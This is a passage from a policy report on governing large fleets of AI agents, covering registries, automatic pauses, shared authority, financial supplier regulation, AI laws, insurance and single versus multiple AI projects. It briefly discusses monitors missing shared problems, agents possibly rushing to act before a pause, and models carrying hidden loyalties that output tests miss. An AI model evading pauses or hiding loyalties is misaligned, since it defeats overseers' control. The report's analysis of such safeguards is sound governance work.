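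Who can separate agents depends on who governs them. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents governed by one organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. A company can separate its own agents today. Where several organisations share rules, it needs the others' agreement, and on the open internet no one can give that agreement.

### Agent identities and registries

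An agent identity is a credential that links an agent to the operator responsible for it, much as a certificate links a bank's website to the bank. A registry lists these identities. If one operator's agents begin spreading a false instruction, a platform can block them all at once and warn the agents they contacted.

Identities deter misuse only if operators can't easily get new ones. A criminal running an open-weight model won't register voluntarily, but banks and shops could refuse to deal with unidentified agents.

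Whoever runs a registry could track people's agents or disconnect political opponents' agents. Dividing registration among several registries reduces that risk, but then one careless registry can undermine the others. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, created false ones for Google, and someone used them to intercept the internet traffic of people in Iran.

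Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the infrastructure that is still missing. Companies' own inventories are further along. Goodwin reports that in July 2026 the EU's financial supervisors encouraged firms to keep continuously updated inventories of their technology, including AI components. The EU AI Act also provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but one entry can cover a product that runs as a million agents.

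### Pauses triggered by abnormal behaviour

An automatic pause stops agents when, for instance, refunds suddenly rise to ten times their usual rate. Operators can build one into the harness, and providers can build one into their service. If 10,000 agents each wrongly pay out $100 a minute, a pause after five minutes limits the loss to $5 million, compared with $60 million after an hour.

A monitor that checks every minute and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks will stop a fleet of agents about five times a year when nothing is wrong. At the provider layer, each false alarm would cause an outage for every customer. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more monitors helps only up to a point, because monitors that share a weakness can all miss the same problem.

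Stock exchanges have used automatic trading halts for decades, with mixed results. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. Agents that expected a pause might also rush to act before it began, although nobody has shown that they do.

In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks effective enforcement.

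### Shared authority and outside audits

Shared authority makes it harder for a few people at a provider to abuse its agents. Suppose five employees can each change the agents' standing instructions, and each has a 5% chance of being willing to misuse that power. The chance that at least one is willing is 23%. If three of the five must approve every change, the chance that at least three are willing is about 0.1%.

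The real figure would be higher, because a chief executive can appoint five loyal people. Outside auditors are harder to choose for loyalty, but they need access to training data, since testing only a model's outputs can miss a hidden loyalty. They also need to start work before developers make the main design decisions. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), which argues for dividing power over AI as constitutions divide political power, cites research showing that regulation concentrates on the period after those decisions.

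Requiring several approvals can delay an urgent repair, so a company could let any one of five employees stop the agents but require three to restart them or change their instructions. But one mistaken or malicious employee could then cause an outage. Such arrangements are mostly voluntary, though Illinois will require outside audits of large developers from 2028.

### Staged release

Providers can give defenders a strong model before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This reduces misuse for a time but increases the risk from exclusive access. Setting a fixed end date for the exclusive period and giving early access to several independent groups would reduce that risk. Staged release is mainly voluntary.

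### Rules for critical suppliers to finance

Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating dependence on a few suppliers as a risk in itself. DORA, which has applied since January 2025, lets EU supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers directly. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains that supervisors consider how easily customers could replace a supplier when deciding whether it is critical. Supervisors named the first 19 critical suppliers on November 18, 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

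The 19 critical suppliers include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. On December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, but the officials set no timetable (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). Supervisors can inspect critical suppliers, demand information and issue recommendations, and suppliers can face financial penalties in some circumstances.

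The UK has a similar regime. Its rules came into effect on January 1, 2025, but applied to no company until July 13, 2026, when Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle became the first suppliers the Treasury designated as critical, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). These suppliers must test how they would cope with disruption, report incidents and assess their own resilience, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The Treasury added five more companies on November 17, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, but none of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

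Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury in January to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) cites a survey by two UK regulators that found outside suppliers' AI in 53% of the firms' most important systems. From 2027, firms will have to give regulators more detail about the suppliers they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

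Overseeing cloud providers wouldn't have prevented the disruption of June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable from all of them at once. Both regimes try to make shared suppliers more reliable, but neither limits how many firms may depend on one. The regimes could increase concentration if banks treat official oversight as a mark of quality, although the UK regulators stress that designating a supplier is not the same as authorising it.

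### Laws on advanced AI developers

The other main laws act on the provider layer but pay little attention to how many people depend on a provider.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Concentration | Fleets of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Duties on providers since August 2025 | Number of business users can help decide which models the rules cover | No limit on numbers |
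| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No limit on dependence | Large developers must assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No limit on dependence | No limit on numbers |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 | No limit on dependence | No limit on numbers |

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. Hacker and colleagues criticise the Act for overlooking interactions between agents. They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology is. A similar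 test for agents would count how many people rely on a model.

California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its rule on internal use comes closer than anything else in these laws to covering fleets like the one OpenAI used for mathematics. New York's law will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue, so publicity may deter developers more than the fine.

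Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The three state laws target catastrophes, so an ordinary outage that stopped half the country's booking agents probably wouldn't count as an incident.

### Insurance when many clients lose at once

Insurers rely on their customers not all having losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI agent's mistake. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the mistakes are independent, it will pay more than about $123 million in only one year in 100.

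Now suppose all the companies use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of causing the full loss at every company. The insurer's average annual cost is still $100 million, but in a year when the losses occur it owes $10 billion, so premiums that cover only the average would leave it bankrupt.

Trout and colleagues find that most insurance coverage of agents is currently "silent", meaning that older cyber and liability policies may cover losses from agents without mentioning AI. Insurers therefore haven't priced these losses, and some have begun to exclude AI. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers cover agents explicitly but exclude, for now, losses from the failure of a model provider that many clients share. That would keep insurers solvent but leave operators uninsured when a shared provider fails.

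Insurers also need to specify in their policies whether one bad update that harms 10,000 clients counts as one event or 10,000, because payment limits often apply per event. They need estimates of how many of their clients depend on each model, much as they map how many insured houses stand on one floodplain. If they then charged more for depending on a dominant model, operators would have a reason to diversify, which they mostly lack today.

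The largest losses may need a fund shared by AI developers, or government support. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover and construction projects stalled. Trout and colleagues estimate that if insurers withdrew in the same way after an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage, it could cost the economy several trillion dollars. This estimate describes a worst case, and the lead author works for a company that insures AI, so he would benefit from a larger market. Government support may also encourage developers to take more risks, since taxpayers would cover the losses.

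### One AI project or several?

Some people want a single project to develop the most advanced AI. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop it. In 2024, a US congressional commission on relations with China called for a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

The best argument for a single international project is that it could stop to fix a problem without losing to a competitor. It would also have fewer copies of its models to protect than several projects would. If five projects each have an independent 10% chance of having their model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 41%. A single national project offers less, because it would still race against other countries and might make them race harder.

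The best argument for having several AI projects is that rivals can expose or resist an attempt to seize power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made this case in 2024, when they tentatively opposed merging Western AI projects into one. But with more projects, there are also more leaders who might try to seize power.

Suppose the leaders of each AI project have a 2% chance of attempting to seize power. If there is only one project and an attempt would succeed half the time, the overall risk is 1%. With five independent projects, the chance of at least one attempt rises to 9.6%, so five projects are safer than one only if rivals cut the success rate of an attempt from 50% to about 10%. Rivals with similar models might manage that, but they probably couldn't if one project were far ahead, so the size of the lead is at least as important as the number of projects.

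An international project could give one provider control of a model but require several governments to approve any major change. The host country could still seize the data centres, and governments that disagree might block an urgent repair. Several companies could also run the project's model independently, which would protect customers from outages but not from the model's mistakes. Neither proposal is in force, and competing companies still build the leading models.

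### How the arrangements compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. "Helps" under coordination means agents can work together more easily, and a dash means little or no effect.

| Arrangement | Outages | Shared errors | Spread | Coordination | Abuse from above | Misuse from below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Helps | – | – | – | Helps a little | – |
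| Limits on dependence on one model | Helps | Helps a little | Depends on the fault | – | Helps a little | May harm |
| Separate groups | – | – | Helps | Harms | Helps if administrators differ | – |
| Identities and registries | – | – | Helps | Helps | May harm | Helps a little |
| Automatic pauses | May harm | Helps a little | Helps | May harm | – | Helps a little |
| Shared authority and audits | May slow repairs | Helps a little | – | – | Helps | – |
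| Staged release | – | – | – | – | May harm | Helps for a time |
| Oversight of critical suppliers | Helps | – | – | – | – | – |
| One AI project | May harm | May harm | – | – | May harm | Helps |
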